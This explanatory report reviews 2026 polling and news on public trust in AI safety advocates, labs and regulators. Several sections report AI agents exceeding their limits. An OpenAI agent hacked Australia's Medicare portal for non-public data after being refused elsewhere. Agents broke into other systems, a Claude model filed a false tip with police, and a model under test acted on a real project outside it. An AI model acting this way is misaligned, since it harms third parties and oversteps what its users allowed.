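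A warning can also change what people think of the person who gives it. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* examines how scientists' warnings on subjects other than AI affect beliefs about the scientists' politics and credibility. An AI researcher with no political reputation may therefore acquire one by giving a warning, even before reporters look into the researcher's past.

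### Stories about advocates' money and politics

Weiss-Blatt complained that a few donors fund many of the organisations warning about AI. A newer version of that complaint is about people who make online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley, California, where creators who usually cover romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on warning people about rogue AI. Groups worried about losing control of AI were recruiting such creators.

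As with the organisations, viewers may assume these warnings are independent judgments unless the creators disclose any training or payment. Advocates can reply that most campaigns train their speakers, and that people who would never watch a lecture by Bengio might listen to someone they already follow.

Political donations can also be interpreted in opposite ways. Amodei gave $1 million to a political fund that supports AI regulation, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. This looks like a company buying rules that suit it to Sacks's supporters, and like a man funding a cause he says he believes in to Amodei's.

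Self-interest is a weaker explanation for OpenAI employees' political donations. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that their donations were closer to the politics of Anthropic, a direct competitor, than to those of their own boss. Employees who only wanted their shares to rise would have had little reason to donate this way.

The label "doomer" concerns a person's character rather than money. It groups people who think extinction is nearly certain with people like Evan Hubinger, who put the chance at more than 10%, and it can make both sound like cranks. Coxon called the word "doom" "kind of silly", because serious leaders in the industry had said publicly that AI might cause extinction. But journalists also use "doomer" as shorthand, including in articles that take the people it describes seriously, such as Wong's. None of the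 experiments above tested whether the word lowers readers' trust.

### The scrutiny of Coxon

Coxon's finances made his warning more credible in one way and less in another. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value because he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, or become his to keep. But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reports that he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A sceptic could argue that talk of enormously powerful AI might make the OpenAI shares more valuable. However, his post accused OpenAI too of gambling with people's lives, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company.

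He left after only four months, which supports his sincerity but limits his expertise, because he had little time to learn how the company makes decisions. Axios called him a "whistleblower" in its headline, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. Readers who saw only the headline could have mistaken his prediction about the industry for a disclosure of wrongdoing.

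Conservative commentators focused on politics. Townhall ran Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, under a headline saying the story had become "a lot more complicated", and tagged it with Bernie Sanders, the Democratic Party and "AI fearmongering". Three weeks later on Fox News Radio, Daniel Turner, who runs the energy advocacy group Power The Future, accused Democrats of stirring up fear of AI to win votes (Addvensky, 2026, *Turner*). He compared this with their warnings about climate change.

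Politicians have a motive to use such warnings, but Sanders could use Coxon's warning without having arranged it. Cruz, a Republican, had also called the risk frightening. The comparison with climate change may still matter, because conservatives can infer from it which side the warning belongs to. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow political divisions, a pattern politicians could exploit.

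### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

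The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

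Both accounts could be partly true, because talking with an evaluator can be part of someone's job and still reveal information the company wanted kept private. Outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages to judge. Until then, people can believe the researchers lost their jobs either for being careful or for failing to keep a confidence.

The public may not have cared much about either version. Fortune argues that much of the public saw the earlier coverage of Altman's firing and return as an internal corporate story rather than one about society. People could easily see a dispute over information policies the same way.

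### Whether these stories changed the public's view

Because the surveys above cover only scientists, journalists, companies and parties, they can't show whether stories about funding and motives changed the public's view of safety advocates as a group, effective altruism, Coxon or the three researchers. Participants in Engagious's tests were already sceptical of some warnings in July, but nothing in the tests links their scepticism to news about donors.

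Concern about extinction is only an indirect measure of trust in the people warning about it. YouGov found that this concern was almost unchanged among conservatives since 2023, despite years of criticism of those advocates. Conservatives could have lost trust in the advocates but stayed concerned, especially if they forgot who had first warned them, as the sleeper effect implies.

Signs of an effect on insiders are clearer. The three researchers' letter was about what OpenAI's staff felt free to say, not about public opinion. At Anthropic, co-founder Tom Brown began donating to Republican causes, which Shultz calls a "conservative rebrand". Brown may simply support those causes, but Anthropic was under attack from Trump's allies and had good reason to want Republican friends.

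## How news has affected trust in AI labs

At the end of September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The previous weeks had been full of news about rogue agents and worried employees, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for this question, so the result can't show whether that news lowered trust. Longer-running poll questions are mostly about other subjects, such as AI in general or the businesses that use it.

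### Trust in AI, in businesses and in named labs

Gallup and Bentley University have asked since 2023 whether Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025. The fall ended two years of gradual improvement, though trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among people under 30, trust dropped from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But "businesses" includes a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, so respondents may not have been thinking of AI labs.

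*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) combines the polling company Morning Consult's daily questions about named brands with a survey of 1,048 US adults from May 2026. The table uses net trust, the share of people who trust something minus the share who distrust it. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are calculated from the shares Laughlin gives.

| What people were asked to trust | Source | Latest result | Change |
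|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Laughlin, May 2026 | 36% do not trust it at all | Up from 27% in August 2025 |
| Businesses' use of AI | Gallup, 2026 | 27% have at least some trust | Down from 31% in 2025 |
| AI companies, to use AI responsibly | Laughlin, May 2026 | Net trust of −14 | No earlier figure |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 74% have little or no trust | No earlier figure |
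| Ten AI brands, on average | Laughlin, April 2026 | Net trust of +8.5 | Down from +12.1 in October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Laughlin, March–April 2026 | Net trust of +9 | Down 2.2 points in a year |
| Anthropic | Laughlin, March–April 2026 | Net trust of +8 | Up 1.4 points in a year |
| ChatGPT | Laughlin, April 2026 | Net trust of +18 | Down 1.4 points in a year |

Americans are much more critical of AI companies as a group than of the brands they know. ChatGPT's net trust is twice that of OpenAI, the company that makes it. People can judge a chatbot by whether it helps them, but most know its maker only through the news, if at all.

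The form of the question also affects the results. When Morning Consult showed people a list of statements about AI companies, 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run them and 12% agreed that their leaders are generally credible. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement. Many of Quinnipiac's 74% may have no reason to trust these executives without believing that they are dishonest.

Most people know little about the labs. About 73% had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, and 44% had none on OpenAI. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a survey from early October, 83% were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, whose call for a slowdown had made headlines a few weeks earlier, and 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman. News about a lab can't change its reputation much among people who don't know who runs it, but it may affect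 what they think of the industry.

Laughlin links the fall in brand trust after October 2025 to bad headlines about layoffs, chatbots' effects on mental health, and deepfakes. The timing fits, but Democrats' average net trust fell from above 12 to 7.4 while Republicans' held near 18. If the headlines caused the fall, they mostly affected Democrats. But Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%. Neither the headlines nor loyalty to Trump easily explains both results.

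The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that people can turn against what companies do without becoming more pessimistic about AI, though it has no question about trust in companies. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of respondents opposed to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to affect the United States badly barely changed, from 42% to 39%, a difference well within sampling error.

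### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had the job back. The board was supposed to restrain the company if necessary, so its failure to remove Altman raised the question of whether people could trust it to do so.

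The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,238 registered voters at the end of that month. In its *New Poll*, 59% said the "leadership chaos" increased the need for regulation and 13% said it reduced it. But most voters had said in July that tech executives couldn't be trusted to regulate the industry themselves, so many of the 59% probably already wanted regulation and saw the dismissal as another reason for it.

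The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute ran a second survey after OpenAI decided in 2024 to disband its long-term safety team. The pollsters told respondents about the decision and showed them videos of a new model. Afterwards, 52% viewed OpenAI unfavourably, while 61% viewed Google favourably, according to the institute's *Poll*. This shows how people react when someone tells them the news, but most of the public may never have heard it. In spring 2025, 35% of Americans liked OpenAI and 19% disliked it, according to YouGov's *OpenAI*, a page that tracks the company's popularity.

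None of these polls has a reading from just before the dismissal, so they can't show whether it hurt OpenAI's reputation. Even if it did, OpenAI did not have more critics than admirers eighteen months later.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

There is much more evidence about early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded broader access to Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. At the end of February the Trump administration told government agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

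Customers appeared to take sides at once. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses estimates from Sensor Tower, an app-tracking company. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day on Saturday 28 February, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude's US downloads grew by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the downloads as a sign that consumers were siding with Anthropic.

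These percentages make the change in use sound larger than it was. Lee reports how much uninstalls grew from a normal day, but not how many there were. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday, but some of that drop is probably normal for a weekend. Compared with the previous week, they were down 2%, although visits to the website were down 17%. ChatGPT also had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. If Claude had doubled its mobile users and every new one had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost about 1.7% of its mobile users.

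Over the following month, both Claude and ChatGPT gained users, so the anger at OpenAI didn't stop people from starting to use its product. BriefGlance's *Claude Surges 130% as AI Chatbot Market Hits 44.4M Users* summarises figures from the measurement company Comscore for Americans using chatbots on desktop computers in March. Claude's users rose 130% to 2.66 million and ChatGPT's rose 19% to 33.86 million, but ChatGPT gained more users, about 5.4 million compared with Claude's 1.5 million.

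Anthropic's gains may also have other causes. In February it ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked ChatGPT for introducing advertisements. The Lowdown Blog's *Anthropic's Claude AI Popularity Surges As Paid Subscriptions Double* (2026) lists the commercials as one reason more consumers had heard of Claude. Comscore (2026) attributes the gains to awareness of Claude's features and its performance as well as its reputation.

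Epoch AI, a research group, measured Claude use with surveys of US adults instead of app data. The share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in the first days of March, 4.4% in the middle of the month and 4.3% in early April. The first survey came after the dispute had become public, so it is not a true baseline. Each estimate is also based on only 50 to 90 Claude users. Epoch AI warns that it cannot attribute the increase to any event from these data.

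Data on reputation are just as incomplete. In a May 2026 survey of the reputations of 100 well-known companies, Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). But this was Anthropic's first year in the ranking (The Washington Times, 2026), so its good reputation could predate the dispute. Digiday cites an analysis of online conversation in which Anthropic scored 61.2 out of 100 and OpenAI 55.5 before the Pentagon deal, and Anthropic's score rose afterward. However, people who post about AI companies are not typical of the public. In Morning Consult's tracking of the whole public, Anthropic's net trust rose by only 1.4 points over the year that included the dispute.

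According to YouGov data in Search Engine Journal (2026), the share of Gen Z adults who would consider Claude rose from 14.2% to 28.1% in the second quarter of 2026, and the share who would consider OpenAI rose from 10.1% to 22.1%. The increase for OpenAI suggests that there was no lasting boycott of the company among this group.

Voters' sympathy for Anthropic in the dispute depended heavily on party. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

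Republicans had seemed less united two weeks earlier. In a 25 February poll by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 44% of Republicans who knew of the dispute thought penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security, and 39% called it government overreach. Republicans may have followed their leaders once the administration acted, or the difference could come entirely from the design of the polls. ITIF asked only people who had heard of the dispute, while Change Research described it to everyone and named Hegseth, which gave Republicans a partisan cue.

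The partisan split also had little visible effect on Anthropic's general reputation. Its score in the May ranking differed by one point between Republicans and Democrats, and OpenAI's by 12. Apparently, Republicans either respected Anthropic despite thinking it was wrong about the Pentagon, or had forgotten the dispute by the time they rated the company.

### The disclosures of summer and autumn 2026

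The summer's break-ins by AI agents became public partly because OpenAI and Anthropic reported them, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* recounts. On 9 October Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

Fortune (2026) reported that the summer incidents alarmed people who work on AI, including researchers inside the labs. The incidents' effect on public trust is harder to establish because neither poll measured it before and after the July disclosures. Quinnipiac asked about company leaders after the disclosures but has no earlier result for comparison, and Morning Consult published its report before them.

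Opinion of AI itself improved between two surveys that Navigator Research took after the summer incidents. In September, 42% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. At the start of October, the figures were 46% and 45%. Most of the improvement probably came from Republicans, whose net favourability rose by 16 points after Trump hosted AI executives at a summit. A year of alarming stories evidently had not fixed opinion, which shifted back within a few weeks. The second survey ended on 5 October, days before Anthropic's report, so it could not measure any effect of the autumn disclosures.

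Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) is a monthly survey that began on 9 October, the day of that report. It can show whether AI use fell in the months after the disclosures, but it has no directly comparable figure from before them, because Epoch AI's earlier surveys asked about use in slightly different words. Use is also a poor measure of trust.

### Why disclosure can raise or lower trust

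When a lab discloses an incident, the public learns both that the company was honest about a failure and that its product can break into someone else's computers. Readers who already suspected the product could do this may learn mostly that the company was honest, while readers who assumed AI agents were harmless may become frightened and give the company no credit for the disclosure.

Crisis communication researchers say an organisation is "stealing thunder" when it discloses its own crisis before anyone else does. In a 2005 experiment, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people rated a company as more credible when it did this than when another party revealed the crisis first. Those who found the company more credible also judged the crisis to be less severe.

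This finding applies best to incidents that would have become public anyway. Hugging Face could have told reporters about the break-in, so OpenAI had good reason to speak first. But many failures happen in a lab's internal tests, and nobody outside would hear of them unless the lab disclosed them. The experiment compared confession with exposure, so its result is not evidence that a company gains by confessing something it could have kept secret.

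The timing of disclosure also matters. In July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A lab that discloses an incident late may get the bad publicity without the credit for candour. The number of incidents may matter too, since people can take one disclosure as a sign of honesty but see a pattern in 19.

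Disclosure also hurts other companies. Because most people have no opinion of Anthropic, a story about Claude may affect what they think of AI agents in general. A rival that finds similar behaviour and doesn't disclose it would share the damage to the industry but avoid headlines about itself. Labs therefore have less reason to disclose than the public has to want disclosure, which is an argument for requiring it by law.

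AI companies seem to have room to gain trust by being honest. In Morning Consult's May survey, 13% agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limits and risks of their products, and 33% said the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. If the disclosures of the following months had made an impression, the 13% figure should have risen by the next survey.

### Judging Anthropic by its own standard

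Anthropic has benefited from presenting itself as the careful lab, which gives researchers who fear AI a reason to work there and cautious customers a reason to choose Claude. In Suchman's terms, it claims moral legitimacy as well as the pragmatic legitimacy that comes from useful products. Refusing the Pentagon made the moral claim more credible, because a company that only wanted revenue would have hesitated to risk a $200 million contract.

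When a lab makes safety promises, people compare its conduct with those promises, while they compare other labs with one another. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to unilaterally pause development if its models became too dangerous. This drew a criticism that a lab without such a commitment could not have faced. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said Anthropic was giving up the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing.

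On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a much broader attack. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The accompanying text acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because it alone "portrays itself as an AI safety company".

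The signatories agree on little else. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of speeding up AI. Nate Soares, whose institute warns that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, also signed. Verdon presumably does not think Anthropic is building something that could end humanity. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a charge of hypocrisy, because it requires only that Anthropic's words and actions conflict.

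*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, calls the signatories a "rare coalition". The Center also organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, so this attack came from people who had once counted him as an ally.

Anthropic has long answered such criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better to have safety-minded developers at the forefront than companies that care less about safety. On this view, a lab without leading models would have less influence over industry practice and law, and could not study the most dangerous systems. In his September essay, Amodei added that the leading companies should slow down together, which is consistent with refusing to slow down alone.

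If that argument is right, racing is part of the plan rather than evidence of bad faith. The complaint about weakened pledges is harder to answer. The plan is only better than leaving the field to others if Anthropic behaves differently from them when safety requires sacrifices, and a binding promise to pause gave outsiders one of the clearest ways to check this. Anthropic can reply that promising to stop while others continue would let a worse developer take the lead. But it could use the same reply to excuse almost any relaxation of its rules as long as a less careful competitor exists.

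Khlaaf, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's policy has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Anthropic could satisfy the Center for AI Safety by taking catastrophe more seriously without addressing her objection.

The statement did not deter investors. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center's own newsletter, reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever, and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. But one day was too little time for the statement to change many decisions to buy, and investors care about profits as well as a company's character. Since so few Americans have an opinion about Anthropic, the statement probably mattered more to employees, officials and academics, who know what the company promised.

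### How labs try to shape coverage

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology and business popular with people in the industry. According to Financial Radars' *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* (2026), the programme would report to OpenAI's top global affairs executive. That week the company also proposed policies to address worries about jobs and inequality, including a four-day working week and a public wealth fund that would pay citizens a share of AI's profits.

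Owning a programme gives a lab more control than licensing articles from a newspaper. OpenAI can choose TBPN's hosts and decide how much independence to give them. But viewers who know who owns the show can discount what they hear, and most people who distrust AI executives probably don't watch a programme made for technology enthusiasts. The show may mainly influence investors, founders and journalists. Researchers could test whether the purchase changed the coverage by comparing how the show treated OpenAI and its rivals before and after April.

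Anthropic has put more effort into research, setting up an internal think tank and a "societal-impacts" team to study the risks AI poses to jobs and social cohesion. In its own survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Publishing that unflattering figure supports the company's claim to candour, and is also useful publicity for a lab that wants to look more honest than its competitors. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute sees these efforts as part of a common strategy by the labs to put themselves "in the driver's seat" by helping to write the rules.

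The labs also undermine each other. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated a warning about a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic announced a model so powerful that only selected partners could use it. Altman dismissed this as "fear-based marketing". Someone who hears both men might conclude that AI will take their job and that the people building it accuse each other of dishonesty.

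There is little evidence that these efforts have improved public trust. The Super Bowl commercials are the most likely to have helped, because more people started using Claude after they aired, but selling a product is easier than repairing a reputation. In July, three months after OpenAI bought TBPN, Navigator Research found that 65% of voters in competitive congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% favourably. Nobody has shown that opinion would have been worse without the publicity, although it might have been.

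### Low trust and wide use

More than a billion people use AI, which seems hard to reconcile with the low trust reported in polls. Part of the explanation is that many users live in countries where people say they trust ChatGPT. Its net trust was +80 in Nigeria and +72 in India, compared with +18 in the United States, +11 in the United Kingdom and +3 in Canada. The mismatch between use and trust is mainly in rich English-speaking countries, where the best-known polls also take place.

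In the United States, distrust and use rose together for a while. The share of Americans who said they used chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, although brand trust had been falling since October 2025. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) similarly puts use in the past week at 50%. Even among people with an unfavourable view of AI, 35% told Navigator Research in October that they used it. In the Annenberg surveys, however, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between spring and summer 2026, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. People may be starting to give up AI, or the change may just be due to students being on holiday.

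Regular use of a chatbot is good evidence of pragmatic legitimacy, since people who return to it every week presumably gain something from it. It is weaker evidence that they approve of the company, because an employee may use ChatGPT to meet a manager's expectations and a student may use it because classmates do. Trust also differed by income. Net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly was +11 among people earning at least $100,000 a year and −22 among those earning under $50,000. Higher earners may trust these companies more because they expect to profit from AI.

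People can distrust AI labs without demanding that they close. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons view AI firms negatively but view tobacco and gambling firms far more negatively. Those industries operate legally under heavy restrictions, and many people may want something similar for AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% said companies should slow down.

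Poll answers about whether labs should make decisions also depend on who would decide instead. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI develops. But in the Change Research poll, 42% of voters said a company should decide how its AI is used whatever the military wants, and only 17% said the military should be able to use any important US technology without the company's agreement. People who don't trust a lab to govern itself may still prefer that the lab, rather than the military, decide how its AI is used.

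## How news has affected trust in regulators

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, and most doubt that it can do so well. In June 2026, 78% of 1,007 likely voters wanted compulsory safety measures for advanced AI and 8% wanted no regulation, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The institute is a campaign group, and few people would choose its "no regulation" option, which put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. But other pollsters get similar results. In May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

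In a January 2026 Fox News poll of 1,005 registered voters, 36% had confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly and 63% did not (Fox News, 2026). Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with 39% in 2023 and concludes that Americans increasingly doubt the government. But two polls of this size can differ by about four points by chance, so Fox News's description of the result as largely consistent since 2023 is the better reading. Overall confidence changed little during three years of news about chatbots, extinction and rogue agents.

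The Pew Research Center found a slightly larger change. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of 5,119 US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The British and Asian figures below come from a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG, described in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

| Pollster and year | Country | Confident in government | Little or no confidence |
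|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 2023 | United States | 39% | |
| Fox News, January 2026 | United States | 36% | 63% |
| Pew, 2024 | United States | | 62% |
| Pew, February 2026 | United States | | 67% |
| KPMG, 2023 | United States | 49% | |
| KPMG, 2023 | United Kingdom | 45% | |
| KPMG, 2023 | Japan | 47% | |
| KPMG, 2023 | Singapore | 60% | |
| KPMG, 2023 | India | 70% | |
| KPMG, 2023 | China | 86% | |

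KPMG's figure for the United States is ten points higher than Fox's for the same year. Its British figure is also hard to reconcile with the May 2023 survey in which 68% of UK adults had little or no confidence, which leaves at most 32% who were confident. KPMG's figures are therefore more useful for comparing countries than for showing a trend.

### Party and confidence in government

The national figure in Pew's polls changed little because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two polls, and many people were probably judging the president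 rather than any agency. In the Fox poll, Trump's "MAGA" supporters were one of the few groups in which most people were confident.

Pew's question about companies provides a rough check, because AI companies, unlike the government, did not change hands in 2025. The share of people who doubted companies' ability to develop AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. The gap between the parties shifted by 13 points on companies, compared with 29 on government. If AI news alone had caused these changes, it would have had to affect views of government far more than views of companies, even though companies featured in most of that news.

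### Why people want rules from a government they doubt

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that in early 2026, 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% of Americans thought it had done too much. Pew interviewed people at about the same time. If both surveys describe the same public, at least 51% of Democrats and at least 14% of Republicans wanted more regulation from a government they didn't expect to regulate effectively.

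These answers conflict less than they seem to. Someone who says the government has done too little is criticising its performance, and may doubt that it will do better. A person can also want strong rules under a different president, or from a different level of government. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI but were divided on who should regulate it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 20% wanted states to be free to set their own AI rules, and another 50% would allow this until Congress passes a law.

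Pew found that 67% of respondents lacked confidence in the government and 59% lacked confidence in companies. Yet when the AI Policy Institute asked who should lead on safety standards, 62% chose the government and 24% chose the companies. This is probably because people don't think a company should judge its own products, even if its engineers know them best. That belief is about legitimacy rather than competence, so people can still hold it after reading about a regulator's failures.

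### What predicted support for regulation in Germany

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), the most detailed study of how these attitudes fit together, uses German data from telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over. The polling company Forsa conducted the interviews for the German government's press office in June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, was still a proposal. About 90% of respondents thought there should be legal requirements for AI.

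Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join the variables that depend directly on each other. A program searched for the diagram that best fitted the answers, with a penalty for complexity. It repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to find which arrows were reliable. The researchers used the result to calculate how much one answer could explain the variation in another.

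| What people differed on | Variation in support explained | Support for legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| View of the EU's rules | 32.9% | Not strict enough 93%, appropriate 92%, too strict 73% |
| Voting intention | 13.4% | Left 94%, right 88%, other 84% |
| Had recently seen or heard about AI in the media | 12.3% | Yes 92%, no 82% |

Fear that AI will become uncontrollable explained 88% of the variation in what people thought of the EU's rules, but only 0.4% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Among those who felt this fear most strongly, 48% said the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected it.

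If fear causes these judgments, a frightening news story would convince more Germans that existing rules are too weak, and a regulator could then lose public confidence over an incident at a lab it does not supervise. The story would do little to increase support for regulation, because nearly all Germans already want it.

The study does not establish that the news has this effect. The researchers excluded certain arrows from the network in advance, including any from opinions about regulation to media exposure, so it could not have shown that wanting rules leads people to pay more attention to AI news. The direct link between media exposure and support for regulation also disappeared when they looked only at people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity.

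About 77% of these Germans had never heard of the EU regulation, but only 8% answered "don't know" when asked whether it was strict enough, so at least 69% gave an opinion on a law that was new to them. Such opinions probably reflect general feelings about AI and the EU, and a first major news story about the law could easily change them.

### The Medicare breach

News can hurt a regulator's standing by showing that officials were the last to learn of a problem. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

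- **19 June:** The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from one agency. It then hacks into the Medicare portal, run by Services Australia, and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public. Nobody notices the message until the next afternoon.
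- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that the portal is vulnerable.
- **19 September:** Nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **24 September:** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public.

OpenAI took 83 days to notify the government, and the government took another 14 days to tell the public. The first reports focused on the company. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying OpenAI had taken "way too long". It also dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the documents do, which made the company's delay look shorter than it was.

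Coverage soon turned to the government as well. The same report mentioned an inquiry into why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach themselves. Two days later, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) described gaps in the country's cyber defences and oversight. In November, the government released the emails at a senator's request, and Information Age ran its story under a line about "delays and worries in Canberra".

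The government responded in November by announcing plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator, as The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A new regulator has a political advantage because the public can't blame it for what happened in June. But the AI Safety Institute, which would assess the models, was among the bodies that heard about the breach nine days late.

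Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence" in the agencies that oversee cybersecurity. He cited a review that the government had not published in full, so the public could not fully check the basis for his claim. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

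The available polling does not show whether the breach changed trust in Australian officials. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports surveys by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, in which the share who saw more risk than benefit in AI rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in March 2026 and 65% in the latest survey, published in November. Nearly all of the rise came before the breach, though Xinhua does not say when the latest interviews took place. Concern about AI could also go with either more trust in a government that confronts OpenAI or less trust in one that failed to notice the intrusion.

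### The British testing incident

A regulator can also cause an incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models for dangerous behaviour, was testing an Anthropic model when the model acted against a real software project outside the test. The institute investigated and reported that no harm had resulted.

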